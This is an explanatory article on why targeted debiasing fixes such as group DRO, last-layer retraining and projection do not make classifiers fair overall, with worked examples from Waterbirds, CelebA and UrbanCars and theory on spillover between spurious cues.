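# Why debiasing a model does not remove all bias: the limits of fairness fixes that target known spurious correlations

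## Spurious correlations, and how developers remove them

To build a classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns labels to inputs, developers collect inputs whose labels they already know, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match those labels. The algorithm does not distinguish the patterns the developers had in mind from patterns that happen to accompany the right label in that collection. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount a 2018 case in which a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals was found to be using the metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the picture. The token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia both differed between hospitals, so the token helped to predict the disease. Debiasing means finding and removing such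 a dependence. The feature is often a person's sex, race or religion, and a developer who removes the model's dependence on it may report a fairer model, but the model can still treat people unfairly in other ways.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but should not be relied on by the model. A cue is any feature the model uses to make its prediction, and a spurious cue, or shortcut, is one it should not use. A core feature is relevant to the task itself, such as the state of the lungs in diagnosing pneumonia.

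Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 defined spuriousness in causal terms. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it would not hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80), and that a human would not use it (53); a paper could give several reasons. Calling a correlation spurious is therefore a judgement about what the model is for, and a developer has to make that judgement before fixing anything.

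### Waterbirds

The standard teaching example is a set of bird images from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The researchers cut birds out of one image collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious cue, while the bird's shape is the core feature.

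In this literature, a group is a set of examples that share an attribute, or a combination of attribute and label. Waterbirds has four groups, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists their sizes as follows.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | A model that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 73.0% | always right |
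| Landbird over water | 184 | 3.8% | always wrong |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 1.2% | always wrong |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 22.0% | always right |

A model that classified each image by its background alone would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. It would also misclassify every waterbird over land, but this would be easy to miss because those 56 images can change the average accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, which is zero for this hypothetical model.

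Real networks use the bird as well as the background, so their accuracy falls somewhere in between. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error, it scored 97.3% on average on test images and 60.0% in its worst group. The average depends heavily on the mix of images. The test set has as many birds of each type over land as over water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure, but the researchers calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the model that uses only the background would score 50% on the test set instead of 95%.

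Waterbirds is artificial, and success on it transfers poorly. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. But the problem Waterbirds illustrates also appears outside its training set. *SpurLens* (2025) describes tests of language models that accept images. None were trained on Waterbirds for these tests, yet all showed sizeable performance gaps tied to the background. These gaps may come partly from the odd look of the pasted birds.

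### Three things that people call bias

Waterbirds contains no people, so a network that relies on the background is "biased" only in the sense that it uses a cue it should not. Much of the work on fairness uses "bias" in the same sense, but with a personal attribute as the cue. The usual example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. About 95% of its blond-haired people are women, so a model trained to recognise blond hair tends to use gender as a cue and is least accurate on blond men.

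"Bias" can also mean a disparity between groups of people, where a system works less well for some groups or gives them worse outcomes. For example, some voice assistants fail to understand certain accents. Such disparities can occur even when the system doesn't rely on a shortcut.

"Spurious" is also used to describe stereotypes in a model's output. Asked for a picture of a nurse, an image generator may return mostly women, and asked for a chief executive, mostly men in suits. Bell and Wang point out that most nurses are women and most heads of S&P 500 companies are men, so the correlation in the training data is in some sense accurate. People who object to these pictures object to how the model represents the world, and better prediction would not address that.

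One system can be biased in more than one of these ways. Abusive comments online often mention minority groups, so a filter that learns to treat the word "gay" as a cue for abuse will also remove harmless posts by gay people. In that case, relying on the cue causes the disparity. But evidence about one kind of bias is weak evidence about another. For example, the hair-colour model plainly relies on gender, but Bell and Wang doubt that this does much harm to how anyone is represented. The methods described next come mostly from research on cue reliance, and researchers judge them mostly by worst-group accuracy.

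### How the main fixes work

A targeted fix is a change to data, training, weights or prompt meant to stop a model from relying on one named cue or attribute. The simplest kind changes how much each group counts in training. A developer can discard images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Alternatively, the developer can keep every image and either draw the rare ones more often or multiply their errors by a larger number in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If all four groups are drawn equally often, each image of a waterbird over land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird over land.

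In a comparison by Sagawa and colleagues with tuned training settings, sampling the groups equally raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction, it lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4% to 64.8%. LaBonte and colleagues, who balanced the labels rather than the groups, saw worst-group accuracy collapse over long training runs on two of their datasets. They attribute this to networks memorising the few rare examples, which are repeated during training.

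Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, lets the weights move during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $g$ runs over the groups, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on an input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The goal is to find the $\theta$ that makes the largest average loss in any group as small as possible. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights to update the model.

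Sagawa and colleagues devote much of their paper to a problem with group DRO. A large network can memorise its whole training set, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves nothing to improve. On CelebA, group DRO with default settings reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as ordinary training. The method helped only when the researchers stopped the network from memorising, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. In the tuned comparison, worst-group accuracy then reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

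Retraining only the last layer can work because a network trained in the usual way may already have learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the usual way and got 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. When they tested the same network on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. Even a network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the final layer, which combines the network's internal features into a decision, gave the background too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore refits only that layer, using a small set of images in which all groups are the same size. This takes very little compute, but it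 leaves the background features in the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Augmentation alters the cue in the input and keeps the label. This is easy on Waterbirds, because the birds are cut-outs and a developer can paste the same gull over a forest. For ordinary photographs, developers need a generative model to make the altered version. One such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, searches for a small change to an image that flips the model's decision and adds the changed images to the training set. If making a watermark fainter is enough to change a smile classifier's output, adding the altered picture with its original label trains the classifier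 against using the watermark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this method with group DRO, DFR and two others on five image datasets and found it the most consistently effective.

Projection works on the model's internal representation. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, in their case 300 of them. Simple arithmetic on these lists solves analogies: man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic also produced the analogy in the paper's title. The researchers found that a few dimensions captured much of the gender bias, and that pairs such as "she" and "he" were enough to locate them. If $v$ is a vector of length one along such a direction, then

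$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

removes from a word's vector $x$ whatever part of it lies along $v$. The aim was that "nurse" should end up no closer to "she" than to "he", while "queen", which is female by definition, kept its gender. Later versions do the same inside image networks. They estimate the direction of, say, a watermark by comparing images with and without one, and then set every image to the value typical of clean images. The method assumes that the cue and the core features point in roughly perpendicular directions; where they do not, projection removes some of what the task needs. Whether the rest of the representation still carries the attribute is a separate matter.

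With a language model, the developer can also write the fix into the prompt, for example by telling the model to assess an application without regard to the applicant's race or sex. This requires no training data and no access to the model's internals. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so only a test of the outputs can show whether the instruction had any effect.

### What the developer has to know beforehand

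| Fix | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling groups | A group label on every training example |
| Group DRO | A group label on every training example |
| Retraining the last layer | Group labels on a small set, with enough rare cases to balance it |
| Augmentation | A way to alter the cue alone, and a judgement that the label still holds |
| Projection | Examples with and without the attribute, or word pairs that differ in it |
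| Instruction to a language model | The name of the attribute |

In nearly every row of the table, someone has already identified the cue, and in most rows someone has also labelled it in each example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, call the assumption behind group-robustness and retraining methods ideal, since real biases are hard to foresee and annotate. Imperfect labels can be good enough. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the true label and 37.8% for ordinary training. But a developer would have to suspect gender already to know that lipstick is a good substitute.

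These methods work less well when data is scarce. Delzer and Bender imitated the conditions of a medical project, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. The rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Developers use validation images to choose between versions of a model, but with only two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is a poor basis for that choice. The automatic labelling tool they tried, which clusters images by the regions that drove the model's decision, worked poorly with complex cues and with groups this small. Having several cues at once makes the problem worse, because each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer images in each.

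Some methods do not need group labels for training. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong, assuming that these are mostly cases where the shortcut fails. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a small validation set. Invariant risk minimisation keeps only patterns that support the same classifier across several environments, such as different hospitals. The developer does not have to name the shortcut, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that the method can detect it only if its link to the label varies between environments. Other methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features.

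That last assumption shows why some outside knowledge is unavoidable. Suppose that, in a set of handwritten digits, most images of each digit share a colour. Colour is a shortcut if the task is to read the digit, but it is the core feature if the task is to name the colour. Li and colleagues observe that, in the second case, a method that discards the simplest feature will discard the answer. Their own method assumes instead that the spurious feature is strong enough to separate the exceptions visibly from the rest of their class. *NeuronTune* (2025) sorts fixes by the supervision they need and predicts that methods without group labels will do somewhat worse than those that have them.

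### From 2016 to the present

Statisticians were reweighting data long before the other methods appeared between 2016 and 2023. Bolukbasi and colleagues published their work on word embeddings in 2016. Other researchers had proposed group DRO by 2018, and in 2019 Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds and showed that group DRO needs a guard against memorising when the network is large. *Just Train Twice* followed in 2021, DFR in 2022 and counterfactual knowledge distillation in 2023. Prompt instructions became practical towards the end of that period, as language models got better at following them.

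Researchers still use most of these methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO. Delzer and Bender used group DRO and DFR as established baselines in April 2026. In June 2026, *$A^2$*, a paper on image models, used DFR as a benchmark for a new method. In November 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* considered invariant risk minimisation alongside group DRO and Just Train Twice for text classifiers. It is much harder to establish from research papers how often companies apply any of these methods to deployed products. The fixed word vectors of 2016 have largely given way to models that compute a new representation of a word in each context, but projection is still used. In one recent variant, a language model describes the features likely to mislead an image model, and the method suppresses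 the matching directions without any group labels.

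## What a successful fix proves, and what it does not

When a targeted fix works, the model relies less on the named cue, and its worst-group accuracy usually rises. Both results concern one cue and one set of test examples. A developer who then calls the model fair is relying on a longer argument that needs five premises.

| Premise | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The cue was the only one the model should not use | The model may have other shortcuts, and may rely on them more after the fix |
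| Removing the cue removed the information it carried | A proxy, meaning a feature that is not the protected attribute but carries information about it, can supply the same information |
| The labels are sound | A model that perfectly predicts unfair past decisions will repeat them |
| The score captures the harm | A score can improve because one group does worse, or because the model works less well for everyone |
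| The test resembles use | Real users, inputs and instructions can differ from those in the test |

If any premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, even when the fix did exactly what the developer intended.

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) comes close to making this argument. It describes systems that score job candidates from short biographies. When the training scores contained gender bias, the systems learned to link scores to gender. The researchers then removed gendered words from the biographies, which reduced the gender information inside the systems. They concluded that the retrained systems "cannot reproduce the bias" because the systems had no information about its cause. But the edit reduced that information without eliminating it, and a system may need only a little to reproduce part of the bias. The researchers also compared men's and women's scores on validation data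 and took the result as confirmation. That comparison is good evidence about gender bias in the scores for those biographies, but it is no evidence about bias by age or ethnicity.

### Equal on one attribute, unequal on another

A small example shows that the inference can fail even when the fix is perfect. Suppose 400 people apply for something: 100 have both attributes A and B, 100 have only A, 100 have only B, and 100 have neither. The model accepts all applicants with B and rejects the rest.

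| | B = 1 | B = 0 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 100 of 100 accepted | 0 of 100 accepted | 50% |
| A = 0 | 100 of 100 accepted | 0 of 100 accepted | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 0% | |

For either value $a$ of the attribute A,

$$P(\text{accept} \mid A = a) = P(B = 1 \mid A = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the two acceptance rates are equal. Changing an applicant's A never changes the decision, and there is no gap by A among people who share the same B. Proxies play no part here, because knowing someone's B gives no information about their A. If A is sex, a developer who set out to remove the model's reliance on sex has succeeded completely. If B is religion, the model still accepts every member of one religion and nobody from the other. The case is extreme by design, so it shows only that the inference is invalid, not how often it goes wrong.

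Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, state a general form of what a fix can guarantee. Their method trains a model to satisfy

$$\hat{Y} \perp \mathbf{B} \mid Y$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction, $Y$ is the true label and $\mathbf{B}$ is now a list of attributes that could bias the model. The condition means that, among examples with the same true label, the attributes on the list give no information about the prediction. In diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, for instance, the model should be as likely to detect the disease in a younger patient as in an older one. The researchers prove that, if their causal assumptions hold and the list is complete, a model that meets the condition does not depend on shortcuts. If the list omits an attribute, the model can remain biased through it. They also point out that a model that gives everyone the same answer meets the condition, so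 developers have to require accuracy as well.

### Why data alone cannot identify a spurious correlation

Whether the model in the table is unfair depends on what B represents. If B = 1 means that an applicant has a driving licence, and the job is driving a bus, then accepting only applicants with B = 1 is reasonable. The 400 decisions would look the same if B were irrelevant to the job.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) write in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that it is theoretically impossible to mitigate shortcuts without any prior assumptions. They cite *ZIN*, in which Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this for data that come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which example came from which. The algorithm receives only inputs and labels. In their proof, a feature is spurious if it does not directly cause the label. The theorem also requires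 the spurious features and the label to have a non-zero joint probability. Under these conditions, for any process that could have produced the data, another process would produce exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with at least one of the spurious features directly causing the label.

The example has two features, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Each feature matches the label in some data points but not others.

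| Pattern | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

The same pooled data can arise in two ways. In the first, shape determines the label with 75% reliability, and colour follows the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. Both features therefore match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples. In the second, colour determines the label with 85% reliability, and shape follows the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% on average. Both features again match the label in 63.75% of examples, and each of the other three combinations of match and mismatch also has the same frequency in both cases. A model trained on the pooled data will use shape, colour or both, and any of these choices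 will be wrong in at least one case.

The general proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be built up in any order. If $v$ is the invariant feature, $s$ the spurious one and $y$ the label, then

$$P(v, s, y) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)\,P(v \mid y, s)$$

The right-hand side describes a process that starts with $s$, produces the label from $s$, and then adds $v$. This process generates the same data, but the two features have swapped roles.

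Lin and colleagues then built both versions out of coloured digits. At test time, the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of cases, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy when shape causes the label | Test accuracy when colour causes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
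| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to guess the environments, assuming that this model relies on the shortcut. Ordinary training favours colour because it is the better predictor in the pooled data, so the assumption is right when shape causes the label but badly wrong when colour does. Invariant risk minimisation did well in both cases because it was given the environments, and comparing them shows which feature has a stable relationship with the label. When shape causes the label, shape matches it 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

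Other information, such as when or where each example was collected, can sometimes replace a record of the environments. Lin and colleagues prove that, within their framework, this requires two conditions. Dividing the data by this information must never change how the invariant features relate to the label, and for every spurious feature, some division must change how it relates to the label. They tested the idea on CelebA with a smile-detection model that tends to use gender as a cue. Using seven other annotations, including youth and eyeglasses, raised the lowest test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3% without any gender labels. Using only one annotation gave no improvement. A developer needs some knowledge of how the data arose to judge whether the conditions hold.

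The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that need no bias labels, if their assumptions fit the data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents one that searches a trained image classifier for suspect features, using held-out images with ordinary class labels. Suppressing those features raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA. The method works best when the classifier makes enough mistakes to learn from. On CelebA, the features it found were only weakly related to gender, so a developer who checked only the gender label might have missed them.

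Even perfect knowledge of causes would not settle what is fair. Suppose a company's managers preferred to hire men, and the training labels record whom they hired. Sex is then a direct cause of the label, which makes it an invariant feature by Lin and colleagues' definition. A method that kept all direct causes would therefore keep sex as a feature.

### Who decides what counts as spurious

The four practical reasons that Bell and Wang found for calling a correlation spurious each leave a further question for someone to answer.

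Whether a correlation is relevant depends on how the developer defines the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, of a person posing with a tench they have caught. The possible labels include "tench" but not "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer probably cared about the person too. Whether a correlation holds in new data depends on which data the developer chooses. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, and one that holds in photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent. Using human judgement as the standard assumes that people agree, but studies have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. Developers may also want a model to avoid human prejudices rather than copy them. Judging a correlation by the harm it causes requires deciding which harms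 matter and to whom.

The reasons for treating a correlation as spurious can also conflict. Bell and Wang describe the link between online abuse and mentions of minority groups as stable, so a developer concerned only with accuracy on new data could reasonably let a comment filter use it, but one concerned with harm could not. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but it could still be useful for prediction.

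The developer usually decides which cues are improper by choosing which attribute to label and which test to run. Bell and Wang argue that this is a choice about values as well as a technical one. They cite a proposal that people with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests. A rejected job applicant might well object to a correlation that the employer considers relevant. The premise that a model had only one improper cue is therefore partly a judgment about what is proper, and more training data cannot settle that judgment.

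### What researchers say about their own methods

Researchers who develop fixes often warn against reading too much into them. LaBonte and colleagues say their methods could do harm if practitioners applied them in place of rigorous bias studies. The methods improve worst-group accuracy, but the researchers say anyone deploying a model should first evaluate it against several other fairness criteria. They also doubt that their findings would carry over to data in which the cue and the label always occur together. Kavak and colleagues explain why every method of this kind fails on such data. If no waterbird appears over land, the data gives no basis for separating the bird from the background, and the developer needs guidance from outside the data.

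*Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as a person's age from a photograph, when ethnicity is a spurious cue. Existing fixes mostly assume a fixed set of labels or groups, so developers cannot apply them directly to such models. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a procedure that traces social bias in language models to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Disabling heads can make a model's text worse in a way that lowers its bias score, so someone who checked only that score could release a more damaged model, believing it was fairer. The paper recommends checking the quality of the text too, and says its findings are no reason to stop measuring bias.

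Few researchers claim that a targeted fix makes a model fair overall. Most claim that it improves accuracy for the worst-served group or reduces the model's dependence on a named attribute, so showing that the model is still unfair overall does not refute them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls bias mitigation unreliable, notes that current techniques can create new biases, and says that complete algorithmic fairness may not be technically feasible.

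If complete fairness is out of reach, waiting for it would leave known harms in place. When a developer stops a comment filter from deleting harmless posts that contain the word "gay", the people who wrote those posts benefit, even if the filter has other faults. Kavak and colleagues argue more formally that when some biasing attributes are unknown and the input contains no usable proxies for them, blocking the known ones is the best approximation available. The safety report also cites studies in which reducing bias often involved no significant loss of accuracy. But this defence of partial fixes assumes that the fix does not make the model's other biases worse, and a developer can find that out only by testing for them.

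## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

A fix can reduce the bias it targets and still leave a model more biased in some other respect. Researchers call any change in a bias that the fix did not target "spillover". Spillover can be helpful, and not every fix causes it. Small mathematical models make the causes of harmful spillover easy to see, and experiments with both photographs and language models have found it.

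### How weight moves from one cue to another

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, worked out one cause of this effect in linear regression, where a model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict a number. They studied models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, so the data alone don't determine which set the model learns. Khani and Liang assumed that training ends at the minimum-norm solution, which is the perfectly fitting set of weights whose squares have the smallest sum, because earlier work had shown that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, converges to solutions of this kind.

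Training that favors small weights leads a model to use a spurious feature even when the feature adds no information. Suppose there is one training example, the target is 2, and every available feature equals 1.

| Features available | Weight on each feature | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| One core feature | 2 | 4 |
| One core feature and one spurious feature | 1 | 2 |
| One core feature and two spurious features | 2/3 | 4/3 |

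The model uses all the features because spreading the prediction over more of them keeps the weights small. If a developer removes one of the two spurious features, the weights on the remaining features grow to compensate. The weight on the other spurious feature rises from 2/3 to 1, which makes the model more sensitive to it, even though the core feature gains the same amount of weight.

For any number of spurious features, Khani and Liang prove that the weight on feature $i$ is

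$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\theta^{\top}\Pi\beta_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat{w}_j\,\beta_i^{\top}\Pi\beta_j}{1 + \beta_i^{\top}\Pi\beta_i}$$

Here $\theta$ lists the true weights of the core features, $\beta_i$ describes how spurious feature $i$ depends on the core features, and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that the training examples cover. The first term in the numerator measures how closely the spurious feature tracks the target in the training data. The sum subtracts what the other spurious features contribute. In the example, the formula gives $\hat{w}_1 = (2 - \hat{w}_2)/2$. The two weights are equal when both spurious features are present, so each is 2/3. Removing the second feature sets $\hat{w}_2$ to zero, which raises $\hat{w}_1$ to 1.

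The formula implies that removing one spurious feature increases the weight on another when both have positive weights and tend to occur together in the training examples. If the two are unrelated, $\beta_i^{\top}\Pi\beta_j$ is zero, and removing one leaves the weight on the other unchanged. If they are negatively related and both have positive weights, removing one lowers the weight on the other.

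Removing a feature can also harm some people and help others. The full version of the example has three core features, each with a true weight of 2. One spurious feature equals the first core feature minus three times the second, and the other equals the first minus three times the third. Only the first core feature is non-zero in the training example, so both spurious features are indistinguishable from it there. Writing the spurious features in terms of the core features gives the model the following effective weights.

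| Core feature | True weight | Both spurious features kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

For a person whose second feature is 1 and whose other features are 0, the right answer is 2. Removing one spurious feature moves the model's prediction from −2 to −3, further from the truth. For a person who has only the third feature, it moves the prediction from −2 to 0, closer to the truth. Removing both spurious features would help both people, but Khani and Liang prove that doing so does not always help. Even when a spurious feature is statistically independent of the target, removing it can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features of the people in the test.

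The effects were uneven in real data too. In one experiment, a model judged whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, and the researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral marker. The largest difference in accuracy across the terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8 on harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 on toxic ones. But accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless ones and falling by 40 points on toxic ones, so the model flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse. Part of that fall may reflect bad labels, since the researchers noticed that human raters had marked remarks such as "username is gay" as toxic.

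The researchers tested the two-cue theory directly on the CelebA photographs. A small network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, using the photograph and separate annotations as inputs. One version received annotations for hair colour and earrings, and the other received only the earring annotation. To measure reliance on earrings, the researchers compared ordinary accuracy with robust accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct only if the answer stays right whichever value the earring annotation takes. The difference was 15.4 points with the hair colour annotation and 16.8 points without it. Removing that annotation also lowered accuracy for people who wore earrings but no lipstick, already the group with the lowest accuracy, from 37.0% to 33.3%. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but the 1.4-point increase in reliance on earrings is small.

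### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues found much larger effects in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using UrbanCars, a dataset they built for the purpose. The title refers to the fairground game in which one mole pops up as the player hits another. Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

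In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. The object also matches it 95% of the time, independently of whether the background does. With two types each of car, background and object, there are eight groups. According to *GRIT* (2025), a paper that uses the same dataset, the 4,000 training images for each type of car divide as follows.

| Which cues match the car | Training images per type of car | Share |
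|---|---|---|
| Background and object | 3,610 | 90.25% |
| Object only | 190 | 4.75% |
| Background only | 190 | 4.75% |
| Neither | 10 | 0.25% |

Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because it mostly reflects the images in which both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore measured three gaps, each showing how far accuracy falls below the average, weighted to match the training mix. The background gap covers images in which only the background misleads, the object gap covers those in which only the object does, and the third gap covers those in which both do.

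| Training method | Cues labelled | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Background, only to choose when to stop | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
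| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Given labels only for the background, group DRO cut the background gap from 14.6 points to 4.2 and lowered average accuracy by less than two points, but the object gap rose from 11.3 points to 26.9. On images in which only the object was misleading, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 69.1%. A developer who knew only about the background could miss this harm. When the researchers supplied labels for the object instead, the problem reversed, and the background gap doubled. DFR showed the same pattern more weakly.

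With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced all three gaps compared with ordinary training. But average accuracy fell by about six points, and the background gap stayed larger than when group DRO targeted only the background. Some fixes are also impractical because there are only ten images of each type of car in which neither cue helps. Cutting all eight groups to ten images leaves 80 of the 8,000, and a model that Li and colleagues trained this way reached an average accuracy of only 71.1%.

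Methods that guess the cue also had this problem. Just Train Twice and environment inference both train a reference model briefly and assume that it has learned the shortcut. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), an ordinary network's answers on UrbanCars matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 71%. The cues these methods detect therefore depend on when the reference model stops training.

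| Method | Epochs of training for the reference model | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None needed | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| Environment inference | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| Environment inference | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

One extra epoch reversed which cue each method suppressed and which it strengthened. Even a general training technique with no fairness aim can reduce one bias while strengthening another. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image over another, reduced the object gap from 11.2 points to 4.8 but raised the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0.

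### When a spurious cue gives the right answer

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on the remaining cue, but there may be another explanation. In images where only the object misleads, the background by definition points to the correct answer. A model that stops using the background loses that cue, so its accuracy on those images can fall even if it relies on the object no more than before.

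Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, made this explanation precise. In the simplest version of the theory, a classifier adds up votes from a core feature and several spurious cues. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training has a vote of size

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The classifier sums the contributions of all cues. Cues that point to the right answer raise the total, misleading cues lower it, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. A fix that fully neutralises a cue sets its contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

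In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and three cues agree with it 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The core feature's vote is therefore 1.4, and the cues' votes are 2.9, 2.0 and 0.4. The table shows the total vote for images in which the core feature is right.

| Cues that mislead | No fix | 95% cue neutralised | 95% and 88% cues neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
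| None | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| The 88% cue | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| The 88% and 60% cues | 1.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| All three | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Neutralising the strongest cue makes the model misclassify two groups it had classified correctly, because that cue had been outweighing the 88% cue in both. The model does not rely on the 88% cue any more than before, since that cue's vote stays at 2.0. Neutralising the 88% cue as well makes the model classify every group correctly, because the core feature outweighs the 60% cue, which the model still uses.

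Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralising another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit that pattern. When group DRO had only background labels, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.5% in the worst group, images in which both cues were misleading, but fell by 17 points on images in which only the object was misleading. A developer who checked only the worst group would have missed that drop.

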